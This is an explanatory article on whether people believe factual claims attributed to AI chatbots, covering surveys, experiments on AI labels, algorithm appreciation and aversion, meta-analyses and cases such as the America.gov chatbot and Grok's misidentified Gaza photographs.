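# Belief in claims made by AI, and whether corrections of AI errors hold

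## What an AI-sourced claim is and how belief in it is measured

An AI-sourced claim is a statement of fact that comes from an artificial intelligence system or is attributed to one. Most such claims now come from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, which answer typed questions in ordinary sentences. Psychologists and communication researchers study whether people believe these claims more or less readily than the same claims from a person, and whether people stop believing false ones after a correction. Their findings depend a good deal on which claims they count as AI-sourced and how they measure belief.

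A case from September 2026 shows why. The Trump administration had just launched America.gov, a website with a chatbot that draws its answers from official sources. President Trump maintains, falsely, that he won the 2020 election. The chatbot answered that Joe Biden had won it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, posted a screenshot on X with the comment "Finally, a straight answer from someone in the Trump administration", according to AFP's *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). By the next day, the chatbot responded to a question about fraud in that election only by declining to comment on past elections. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the refusals began earlier, while Trump was still speaking at the launch. Nobody outside the administration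 knew whether officials had changed the settings.

Audits and recounts had settled the matter years before, so the screenshot added a new source but no new evidence about the election. Some of its influence may have come from machine authority, the extra weight a claim gains because its audience hears that a machine made it. But the machine also belonged to the administration its answer contradicted, and an admission from the other side is persuasive whoever makes it. Real cases nearly always combine several influences like this, which is why so much of the research consists of experiments.

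### Three kinds of claim

Schiff's followers encountered an AI-attributed claim, which is a claim that people are told an AI made, whether or not one did. The attribution can be false because anyone can fake a screenshot, and experimenters often present human-written sentences as an AI's.

If a campaign worker copied the chatbot's sentence into a leaflet without naming a source, readers would see AI-made content (text, images or video that an AI produced) without knowing it. Unless they suspected that an AI wrote the sentence, their opinion of AI could hardly affect whether they believed it, so any persuasion would have to come from the wording.

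The person who typed the question into America.gov was in a third position, as a participant in a conversation. This person knew an AI was answering, had chosen the question, and could object or ask for more. The AI tailored its reply to what the person had typed. Attitudes to AI, the quality of the text and the back-and-forth all affect belief at the same time in this position, and separating their effects takes some ingenuity.

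Evidence about one of these situations applies poorly to the others. If readers believe a news item less because of a notice that an AI wrote it, we can infer little from this about their belief in the leaflet, which has no notice.

### How the claims enter public debate

The most orderly way for an AI-sourced claim to reach readers is in a labelled article. The publisher or platform attaches an AI label, a notice that an AI wrote the item or helped to make it. Several jurisdictions now require such disclosure. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) point out that the rules require disclosure but don't address what viewers do with it.

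Pasted answers, like Schiff's, come with less context because the reader of a screenshot usually cannot see what came earlier in the exchange. The reader also cannot count on getting the same answer again. Anyone who tried to check Schiff's post a day later by asking America.gov about the election would probably have received a refusal.

AI-written search summaries reach people who did not seek out an AI. Google, for example, places one above its links for many queries. It turns summaries off for some breaking news, but the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes them still appearing for background questions about the same events. Some readers notice that an AI wrote the summary and others presumably don't, so the same text may be an AI-attributed claim for only some of its readers.

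Users of X can also tag Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, under someone else's post. Its reply appears in the thread, so one person's question to a chatbot produces an AI-attributed claim that everyone reading the thread can see. In the summer of 2025, many users asked Grok about a photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza. Grok answered that she was a Yazidi girl from Iraq. DW traced the picture to an Associated Press photographer, who had taken it in Gaza City on 26 July 2025, but by then many users were repeating Grok's answer as proof that the image was a lie. Grok also wrongly placed a different photograph of a starving Gazan child in Yemen in 2016. Al-Monitor (2025) reports that users then accused the French newspaper *Libération*, which had printed the photograph, of manipulation.

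### How many people use AI for facts, and how far they say they trust it

*Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey by Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use chatbots. Roughly four in ten use them to look for information, and 13% use them for news. Six in ten adults have read AI search summaries, and another tenth are not sure whether they have. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic they were curious about, up from 37% eleven months earlier.

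The Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% in 2025, and only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them how reliable a news source is. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a US survey of 1,036 adults in July and August, only 4% named a chatbot as the first place they go to check news about the midterm elections, though almost nobody had in 2024. The most common answer, at 37%, was an internet search, which may well show them an AI summary anyway.

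It is harder to measure how much people trust what they find, because each pollster asks a different question. The table also includes a Pew Research Center figure on people who have seen AI search summaries.

| Survey | Who answered | The trusting answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults | Trust chatbots "a great deal" or "quite a bit" for information about the government | 7% |
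| AP-NORC | US adults | Extremely or very confident that information from AI is reliable and factual | 9% |
| AP-NORC | US adults | Chatbot results are always or often based on factual information | 16% |
| Quinnipiac University | US adults | Can trust AI information most or almost all of the time | 21% |
| Reuters Institute | General public, many countries | Trust news from AI chatbots | 20% |
| Reuters Institute | Chatbot users, many countries | Trust news from AI chatbots | 44% |
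| Pew Research Center | Americans who have seen AI search summaries | At least some trust in the summaries | 53% |

Much of that spread comes from how the questions are worded. AP-NORC got both 7% and 16% from the same people within two weeks. The share of people who say results are usually based on fact is nearly as high for chatbots as for the news media (18%), but far more people trust national newspapers than chatbots for information about the government.

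The rest of the gap comes from who is answering. The Reuters Institute found that 17% of people who do not use chatbots trust them for news, so the overall figure of 20% mostly reflects the opinions of non-users. Distrust keeps some of them away. About three-quarters of American non-users told the Pew Research Center that doubts about accuracy were a major or minor reason they don't use chatbots. Using a chatbot may also build trust in it. A survey taken at one time can't measure how much of the gap each effect explains.

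It is also unclear whether stated trust is rising or falling. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans with little or no confidence in AI information fell from 64% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, a drop well beyond the margin of error. Quinnipiac University found hardly any change between April 2025 and March 2026. The polls covered different periods and asked different questions, so both may be right.

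A person's general opinion of AI is a poor guide to what they will do with a particular answer. In response to an AP-NORC question, only 9% of Americans said they would be very or extremely likely to consider information factual if "an AI bot or agent" had verified it, compared with 49% for scientists and 12% if friends and family believed it. Given those results, a verdict from Grok would be expected to persuade few people, yet many repeated one. They may have belonged to the minority who trust AI, or they may have wanted the photograph to be false and would have welcomed that answer from anyone.

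### What researchers count as belief

The most common measure is perceived credibility, which is how accurate or trustworthy people rate a message or its source. It takes one question and a few seconds, but it is easy to distort. Mitrevska and colleagues note that a conspicuous label can reveal to participants what the experimenter is looking for, and that a rating given afterwards cannot show whether the label changed what people saw or what they were willing to say.

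Researchers measure attitude change by asking for people's views on an issue before and after they read a message, or by comparing readers with a group that read nothing. The results can differ from ratings of trust, since a reader can rate an AI's argument as untrustworthy and still move closer to its position.

Willingness to share matters because sharing spreads false claims, but people share claims for many reasons besides believing them. Schiff presumably already knew who won the 2020 election. He shared the chatbot's answer because it was awkward for his opponents.

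Researchers can also measure belief by whether people rely on a claim in later reasoning, which can reveal a belief they would deny holding. Someone who read that the Gaza photograph came from Yemen, and then read a correction, may well answer "Gaza" when asked where it was taken. A researcher can instead ask, some minutes later, how careful *Libération* is with its pictures. If the person rates the newspaper lower and cites the Yemen mix-up, the false claim is still affecting their reasoning.

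Behaviour, such as what people click on, buy or vote for, is the most convincing evidence of belief and usually the most expensive to collect. Surveys that ask people about their behaviour are only a partial substitute. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that 4% of all respondents say they always or often click through from an AI answer to the original source. Only 9% of respondents in those markets use chatbots for news, so that would be nearly half of the users, which seems high. The Institute warns that people misremember such things and tend to give answers that flatter them.

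### Discernment

To find out whether people have become better at telling true claims from false ones, researchers compute discernment, which is average belief in true claims minus average belief in false ones. None of the measures above shows whether this has happened. In the invented example below, three groups rate how likely four claims are to be true, from 0 to 100. One group sees no notice, another sees a general AI label on every claim, and the third sees a specific warning on only the two false claims.

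| Claim | No notice | AI label on everything | Warning on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 80 | 65 | 80 |
| B (true) | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| C (false) | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| D (false) | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Average, true claims | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| Average, false claims | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| **Discernment** | **30** | **30** | **45** |

The general label cuts belief in both the false and the true claims by 15 points, so readers become more doubtful but no more accurate. An experimenter who had tested only claims C and D would have rated the general label and the specific warning equally effective.

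A label can also reduce discernment. If it made readers halve their belief in everything, the averages would be 35 and 20, and discernment would drop to 15. When a chatbot is right nine times in ten, readers who doubt everything it says doubt nine true claims for every false one. A label can also affect items that don't carry it. Mitrevska and colleagues cite earlier work in which warnings on some items made the unmarked ones seem more credible, so a careful study has to measure belief in those as well.

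*Label Over Logic?* (2026) used a similar calculation, with sound and faulty arguments in place of true and false claims. Its 505 participants judged news comments with and without logical fallacies. Each participant saw one of five source conditions: a human, an AI, one of two combinations of human and AI, or no source. The wording of the comments was the same in every condition. The researchers chose the sample size to detect an interaction between source and fallacy. This interaction tests discernment, because it shows whether the gap between people's judgements of good and bad arguments widens or shrinks when the stated source changes.

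### Separating the label from the author

The right way to isolate a label's effect is to give two groups the same text and change only the stated author. Any difference in belief beyond chance must then come from the label. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people the same human-written Airbnb profiles, presenting them to some as a person's work and to others as an AI's.

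No participant in that experiment read anything an AI had written as part of the comparison, so it could not show whether AI text is more convincing than human text. Answering that takes a design that varies the label and the true author separately. These average belief scores are again invented:

| | Readers told a person wrote it | Readers told an AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | 60 | 52 |
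| An AI wrote it | 68 | 60 |

Comparing the cells within either row shows that the AI label lowers the score by 8 points, and comparing those within either column shows that the AI's text raises it by 8. AI text is therefore more persuasive than human text in this example. A study that varied only the label would cover just one row. It would correctly find the loss of 8, but readers might mistake this for evidence that AI text is less persuasive. A study that compared only honestly labelled texts would find a score of 60 for both and miss the two effects, because they cancel out.

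Two of the three kinds of claim also fit in the table. AI-attributed claims fill the right-hand column, whoever wrote them. The uncredited sentence in the leaflet belongs at the bottom left, or in an extra column for readers who get no label and have to guess who wrote it.

Mitrevska and colleagues ran a crossed design of this kind with faces. Thirty people looked at real and AI-generated portraits marked "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all, while the researchers recorded brain activity and eye movements. The brain responses they analysed differed with the label and not with the true source. However, people's gaze rested more briefly on each point of an AI-generated face, whatever its label. A study that varied only the label would not have detected this difference. With thirty participants and only portraits, the study is weak evidence about factual claims, and it is more useful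 here for its method than for its result.

In studies of conversation, researchers can use a crossed design, in which they vary whether participants are told that a person or an AI is typing, and separately vary which one really is. But even then, the wording differs between groups because each participant asks different things and gets different replies.

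## Why people might trust a machine more, or less, than a person

There are equally good reasons to expect that labeling the same text as AI-written would raise or lower belief in it. People may assume that machines are objective, or they may stop trusting a machine as soon as they see it make a mistake. Both ideas have experimental support, but most of it comes from studies in which people took advice or chose who should make a decision. Few of those studies measured belief in public claims, so they suggest how an AI label might affect that belief but provide little direct evidence.

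### The machine heuristic

The machine heuristic is the mental shortcut that machines are objective and accurate, so information from them is probably true. The media researcher S. Shyam Sundar described it in 2008, in a theory of how people judge credibility online. He argued that people who face more information than they can evaluate judge it by surface features. A sign that a machine is the source can trigger the machine heuristic, which readers then apply without looking hard at the content.

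Sundar based this partly on an earlier experiment with Clifford Nass. Participants read identical online news stories, but some thought news editors had selected them and others thought the computer had. The second group rated the stories as better. Rating a story as better because a computer selected it is different from believing it because a computer wrote it.

Sundar also expected a humanlike interface to weaken the shortcut, so his theory is hard to apply to chatbots, which are machines that talk like people. A plain AI label on an article might make people think of an impartial machine more readily than a chatty reply does.

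The shortcut can also make people trust a machine less. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* separates a positive version, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the belief that they can't make nuanced judgements. The questionnaire developed in *Machine heuristic* (2024) reflects a similar mix of beliefs, that machines are expert, efficient and fair, but also rigid and superfluous. These beliefs suggest that an AI label would increase trust in a report of vote totals more than in a commentary on what the vote meant.

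A theory that allows for both versions can explain almost any result after the fact, unless researchers establish beforehand which version their participants hold. This matters for research on automated news, where the machine heuristic is among the most popular theories. Waddell's *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2025) notes that results in this field include negative and null effects.

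### Algorithm appreciation

Algorithm appreciation means giving a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested for it in *Algorithm appreciation* by changing only how the advice was labeled. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them advice, and let them guess again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below his true weight. Some participants read that it came from an algorithm, and the rest read that it was the average guess of people in an earlier experiment. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only took an average.

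The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

People who thought an algorithm had produced the advice gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who thought it came from other people. If someone first guessed 143 pounds and the advice was 163, a weight of 0.45 would move their guess 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice, to 152. A weight of 0.30 would move it to 149.

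Participants also gave machine advice more weight than human advice when they predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). The last result is surprising because machines are not known for judging romantic attraction well. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict it, the researchers expected on average that people would give more weight to the human advice.

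The preference for the algorithm had limits. In a further experiment, participants chose whose forecast would determine their bonus, and 88% chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. US national security professionals who forecast as part of their work gave little weight to advice from any source. Their forecasts ended up less accurate than those of members of the public who had received the algorithm's advice.

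These studies measured influence, which is better evidence than ratings of trust. But participants were estimating quantities they had no strong views on, and most could win a little money for being right. A person reading a political claim on X often already has a view and gains nothing by correcting it.

### Algorithm aversion after an error

Algorithm aversion means giving a machine's advice less weight than equally good human advice, especially after seeing the machine make a mistake. Most people would forgive themselves for choosing a bad route to work but might stop using a satnav that chose the same one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested for this difference in five studies with real data and small cash prizes.

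In the first study, 361 participants played the part of a business school admissions officer and used past students' applications to forecast how well each had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Before the paid rounds, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true results, another saw the model's forecasts with the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

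People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who had not, even though the model consistently forecast better than people did. The result held when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, and when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. On the airline task, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

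Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet they were still among the least likely to choose it. In the smaller of the two airline studies, the drop in choosing the model was not statistically significant for this group. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's mistakes, which were usually larger, significantly lowered confidence in that person in only one.

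Logg and colleagues point out that these results do not show a general distrust of algorithms, although they are often cited as proof of it. Participants who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or had no preference. The same person can therefore show appreciation for an algorithm before seeing it make an error and aversion afterward.

It is hard to say how often people know that a chatbot has made a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants the right answer after every forecast, but someone who asks a chatbot about history may never learn that the reply was wrong. Famous mistakes are an exception, because thousands of people may hear of them at once. A chatbot can also admit an error and correct it, which the statistical model in the study could not, and that may change how much trust people lose in it.

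### What the meta-analyses found

Because experiments had produced conflicting results, researchers turned to meta-analysis, which pools many experiments to find an average effect and what makes it vary. The effect is usually measured by Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ. Here d is positive when people favoured the AI and negative when they favoured the human. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

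Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people consider whether the AI is more capable than a person at the task and whether the task needs tailoring to an individual. Their capability-personalization framework predicts appreciation only if the AI seems more capable and the task seems to need no tailoring, and aversion otherwise. They tested this on 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured the AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and favoured the human by a larger margin when either failed (d = −0.50).

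MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer an AI's forecast of a product's sales, or its estimate of a painting's period. They are reluctant to let an AI diagnose skin cancer, even though it may do so as well as a doctor, because they want someone to consider their own case.

Coders rated capability and tailoring afterwards for each of 93 kinds of decision, so a rating may not match what a given participant in the original experiments thought. Effects also vary widely within the categories. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports a check that divided the decisions at the median ratings. The average effect in the favourable category was 0.20, but 80% of comparable studies were expected to fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so a new study could easily find aversion even where the framework predicts appreciation. In the framework's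 favour, alternative ways of sorting tasks, by how analytical or emotional they were, did not predict appreciation.

For public claims, such as where a photograph was taken, the framework predicts fairly clearly that trust depends only on whether people think an AI is better than a person at finding the answer. The answer is the same for every reader, so it needs no tailoring. Whether a drug is safe can vary from patient to patient, so people may want a doctor's answer even if they think the chatbot knows more pharmacology.

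Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled a similar amount of consumer research, 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants, and found an average d of −0.21. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person's response to the human would be more favourable than about 58% of responses to the AI. This is compatible with Qin and colleagues' finding, since positive and negative effects can easily average slightly below zero.

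The two teams disagree about robots, however. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, whereas Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms. They may disagree because they selected and classified studies differently, but the conflict is still a reason to be wary of any single moderating factor in either analysis.

The change over time is probably more important. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses had become less negative over two decades, most clearly in judgements of performance and competence, and that aversion was close to zero in the most recent years. *Not all AI is created equal*, an account from Esade, the business school where Valenzuela teaches, dates much of the decline to the period since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. One explanation, under the framework, is that more tasks should meet its first condition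 as people come to see AI as more capable. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a third meta-analysis, of 287 effect sizes, also found a small and shrinking reluctance, though the three presumably share many experiments.

Zehnle and colleagues suggest that resistance to AI is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Effects were smaller in experiments that more closely resembled real life. Someone asked to imagine an AI doctor may object to the idea, yet accept a useful tool already on their phone. Qin and colleagues also found that results depend on the method, with more appreciation of AI when each participant saw only one source and when researchers measured attitudes instead of behaviour. *In Praise of Computation* found that people divided about equally when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings.

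These averages can't be used to estimate how an AI label affects belief in a factual claim. The articles listed in the supplement go up to 2022 and are mostly about advice, hiring, medicine and services, with only a handful on the credibility of news. Experiments with AI-labelled news, and a meta-analysis that pools them, address this question more directly.

### How much should the source matter?

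Probability theory shows how a careful reader should react to a machine, rather than how people do react. It also suggests where labels should have the most effect.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and then a source asserts it. Suppose also that the source would assert the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

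(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Belief should rise to 80%. For a weaker source, with figures of 60% and 40%, the same calculation gives 60%. If a label persuades readers that the source is the weaker one, their belief in the claim should be 20 percentage points lower.

The cost depends on what the reader thought before:

| Belief before | After the 80/20 source asserts it | After the 60/40 source asserts it |
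|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 14% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% | 93% |

A label should therefore have little effect on how readers judge a claim they were already sure about. An experimenter who tests only familiar facts could miss an effect that would be large for claims readers are unsure about.

How much a claim should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely the source is to make it if it is true than if it is false. This ratio can differ from how often the source is right in general. For example, a government chatbot might name Biden as the winner of the 2020 election 30% of the time if he had won, and otherwise refuse to answer, but name him only 1% of the time if he had lost. It would be a poor reference work because it would usually refuse to answer. But if it did name him, a reader who had thought his victory 50% likely should now think it about 97% likely, because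 the chatbot is 30 times as likely to give that answer if it is true.

So far the reader has had only the bare assertion. Now suppose the claim is that a town's water use rose by 40% in a year, and the message adds that it went from 600 to 840 million litres. Anyone can check that sum. If the reader has also seen the two figures in the water company's accounts, it makes no difference whether a person or an AI did the arithmetic:

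P(claim is true | reasons, source) = P(claim is true | reasons)

The essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* holds that a speaker's reputation should count for much less once a listener can judge the speaker's argument. In one of its examples, a man called Arthur hears a famous geologist and a teenager with a long arrest record make claims about rocks without giving reasons. He gives the geologist's claim a probability of 90% and the teenager's 10%, which is sensible when he has nothing else to go on. In another example, two speakers give arguments for their claims about physics, one in detail with references and the other with several leaps of faith, so Arthur can judge the arguments themselves.

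Readers can rarely check everything. Suppose the visible reasons raise belief from 50% to 90%, but the reader has to take the water figures on trust. If a good source then doubles the odds and a weaker one multiplies them by 1.2, belief ends at about 95% or 92%. The source still matters, but the gap between the two sources falls from 20 points to 3. AI labels should therefore matter more for claims made without reasons than for claims that come with them.

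This prediction could fail in several ways. Someone scrolling past a claim may not read the argument for it, and would then treat it like a claim with no argument. Few people can tell a sound argument in physics from a plausible bad one, and an expert may know of contrary evidence that the argument leaves out. In both cases, knowing the source still helps in judging the claim. The label could also change how closely people read, or how strong they think the reasons are. *Label Over Logic?* is useful here because it varied both the stated source and the soundness of the argument.

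### When is it reasonable to defer to an AI?

Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority if it is so much better placed than you to judge a subject that you should believe what it says. On a strict view, its judgment replaces your own reasons instead of adding to them. It is now disputed whether an AI could be such an authority.

The case for trusting a machine more than a person rests on accuracy. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of yes-or-no question, you are right 70% of the time, and your mistakes are unrelated to its mistakes. You will disagree in 32% of cases, made up of 28.5% where the system is right and 3.5% where you are. If you back yourself whenever you disagree, you'll be wrong in about nine out of ten disagreements. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants gave up money by backing themselves in much this way. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) describes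 scholars who conclude from such accuracy that people can have an obligation to rely on an AI's predictions.

The paper itself rejects that conclusion. Drawing on virtue epistemology, which ties knowledge to the intellectual qualities of the knower, it argues that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) gives a different reason for objecting, which is that a language model can't be an epistemic authority if it can't take responsibility or be held accountable. A chatbot's answer may not even count as testimony. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* explains that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present AIs probably lack.

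These objections may settle what to call an AI, but they help less in deciding whether to believe it. People rightly rely on thermometers, which have no intentions and bear no responsibility. Accountability still matters in practice, though. A newspaper that would suffer for printing falsehoods has a reason to check its facts, and readers who know this have some grounds for trusting a story they cannot check. With a chatbot, they have to ask whether its developer faces similar pressure.

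A more serious difficulty for strict deference is that accuracy varies from question to question. The photographer who took the picture of the hungry girl in Gaza City knew where he had been, and had no reason to defer to Grok when it gave a different location. Strict deference could be limited to questions on which a system is an authority, which would exclude this one, but users would first have to work out which questions those are. This is often difficult because chatbots answer questions on almost any subject in much the same tone.

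*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) proposes an alternative called total evidence deference, in which the user weighs the AI's output alongside their other reasons and must continually assess its reliability. This fits the calculations above, in which a source shifts a prior belief without erasing it, and it would have let the photographer keep his prior belief. However, people who are free to weigh a better source against their own opinion tend to give it too little weight. Logg and colleagues' participants moved less than halfway towards advice that was almost exactly right, even when they thought it came from an algorithm. Strict deference would probably produce fewer errors when a specialised system has a long public record and the user has no special knowledge of the question. A chatbot's answer to a disputed political question seldom comes with such a record, so total evidence deference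 is safer there.

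## What happens when the same claim is labelled as AI-written

Experiments that change only the stated author have usually found that readers rate a news item as slightly less accurate when it is labelled as AI-written. The difference is small enough that many studies can miss it. The best evidence so far suggests that the label has little effect on what readers think about the issue the item covers.

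### AI-tagged headlines

Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) published an early large test, *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*, a few months before ChatGPT came out. They showed 4,034 Americans real headlines about the COVID-19 pandemic, each with a photograph. The fact-checking site Snopes had rated every headline either true or false. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline from 1 to 4. In one experiment, 3,029 people each saw between 30 and 42 headlines, with either only AI tags or only human tags. In the other, 1,005 people each saw 20 headlines with a mixture of the two.

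On a four-point scale, the AI tag lowered the average rating by 0.076 points among people who saw one kind of tag and by 0.145 points among people who saw both. These drops are about 2.5% and 5% of the scale's length, or 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations. Longoni and colleagues write them as 7.6 and 14.5 "pp", which normally stands for percentage points but here means hundredths of a point on the scale. The effect was tiny but very consistent across headlines. The AI tag lowered credibility for 41 of the 42 headlines among people who saw one kind of tag, and for all 20 among people who saw both.

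People who see both tags can compare them, which may explain why the effect doubled. They can also guess more easily what the experiment is about.

Participants also rated how much they trusted AI and human reporters to write accurate headlines. Among those who saw one kind of tag, AI reporters scored 2.57 out of 5 and human reporters 3.30, a gap of 18% of the scale. That gap is about seven times the drop in belief in the headlines, so predicting the drop from trust in reporters alone would have greatly overestimated it.

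The tag also did not make readers better at telling true headlines from false ones. Ratings fell by 0.068 for true headlines and 0.085 for false ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Longoni and colleagues told participants that AI reporters were programs that turn data into news "with limited to no human intervention" after the initial programming. Participants may therefore have given lower ratings because the automation was unsupervised, and might have minded less if an editor had checked the result.

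Altay and Gilardi (2024) explained their headline experiments in much the same way. They found that labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy and people's willingness to share it, whether it was true or false, and even when a person had written it. According to the summary in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), this happens because people assume an AI made up the whole story. If so, part of the penalty comes from the label's vagueness. The same label might appear on an article that a reporter tidied with a chatbot and on AI output that nobody read before publication, and readers would assume the second in both cases.

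### How large is the penalty now?

Some recent experiments have found little or no difference between AI and human labels. *Equally Credible?* (Ptaszek and Metzger, 2026) found that people rated news articles about equally credible under either label, and rated social media posts only slightly more credible when they were labelled as human-written. Participants relied on similar cues whichever label they saw. Their existing attitudes to AI did not affect their ratings, which counts against the idea that a label works by reminding people what they think of AI in general. Spearing and colleagues, in an experiment mainly about corrections, found no difference between human and AI bylines.

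Other studies still find that an AI label lowers credibility. Park and Molla found that AI-labelled news seemed less credible in every subject area they tested, although the label's effects on how readable and newsworthy it seemed varied by subject. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, an experiment with 207 people, Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues (2025) found that an AI source seemed less credible whatever the topic. The label did not make people feel more manipulated, and it made them less willing to share the news only when it was political. In *AI-Generated News Content*, Lee, Jhang and Baek (2025) found that readers were less inclined to "like" news they knew an AI had written, and attributed this to lower perceived credibility.

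Two reviews seem to disagree about whether news loses credibility when it is labelled as AI-written. In a meta-analysis of 41 effect sizes from 31 studies, Kim, Lee and Park (2026) found that AI labels reduced the credibility of both the message and its source by a small but statistically significant amount. Liçenji and Hoxha (2026) reviewed 47 studies without pooling them. Most of the results they could extract showed no difference between AI-attributed and human-attributed news, and they concluded that there was no consistent loss of credibility.

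We would expect both conclusions if the penalty is real but very small. Suppose it is 0.1 standard deviations, which lies between Longoni and colleagues' two estimates. An experiment with 100 readers per label would then have about a one in nine chance of producing a statistically significant result, and raising that chance to 80% would take nearly 1,600 readers per label. Most small studies would therefore produce null results, but pooling them can show that they lean the same way. Pooling can also exaggerate an effect if researchers leave null results unpublished, so the average penalty may be a little smaller than the meta-analysis suggests.

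Kim and colleagues looked for factors that change the penalty. A more value-laden topic seemed to make some difference, but the only statistically significant factor was who had really written the article. The penalty for the AI label was larger when the author was a person.

This is puzzling at first, because everyone in a typical experiment reads the same text whatever the label. One possible reason is that readers sometimes disbelieve the label. Suppose a human byline adds 10 points of credibility among readers who believe it. If an AI wrote the article and a fifth of readers can tell, the byline adds nothing for them, and the average benefit falls to 8 points. If a person wrote the article, the average benefit would stay at 10. Another possible reason is that readers credit journalists for features of good human reporting, such as a well-chosen interview, and may withdraw that credit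 when they think a machine was responsible. Machine-written text may have less of this credit to lose.

The pattern may also have nothing to do with who wrote the articles. The meta-analysis compares different experiments, and those that used human-written articles may also have differed in their topics, dates or label wording. An earlier meta-analysis adds to the doubt. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024) also found a small credibility penalty across 30 studies. But the AI label had a more negative effect on readers' broader evaluations of the news when a machine really had written it. The two analyses don't directly contradict each other, because they concern different outcomes. A large experiment that varied the label and the true author separately would be much better evidence than either.

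### Lower ratings, unchanged opinions

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested whether a label that makes a message seem less accurate also makes it persuade fewer people. Their sample was unusually good for this field, with 3,861 adults in Great Britain from a panel that recruits at random from postal addresses. In mid-2024, participants read an article, laid out like a BBC News page, about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. For about half the participants, the article ended with a notice that ChatGPT had generated it.

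The notice lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of its length. Interest in learning more about the policy fell by 3% of its scale. Support for the policy barely changed (a drop of 0.022 points on a five-point scale, p = 0.62), and general concern about misinformation online also changed little. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.09 points either way for the support estimate, so a drop in support as large as the drop in perceived accuracy is very unlikely.

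Half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI and its growing use in news. Wang and colleagues expected this to make the label more damaging, but it made it less so. Their figures imply that the label lowered accuracy scores by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. They suggest that unfamiliarity with AI caused part of the drop, in which case it should shrink as people get used to AI.

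But the null result for support is hard to interpret, because Wang and colleagues asked about support only once, after the article, and every participant read a version of it. We can't tell whether the article persuaded anyone, and if it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans how far they supported a policy, from 0 to 100, before and after reading a message in favour of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written one message for each of four policies: research on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), importing medicines, paying college athletes, and making social media platforms liable for what users post. Few people have firm views on these policies, so the messages had a chance of changing their minds.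 The researchers corrected any factual errors in the messages. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average. Among people who saw a label, 92% believed it, but the label had no significant effect on the change in support, how accurate people judged the message to be, or whether they intended to share it.

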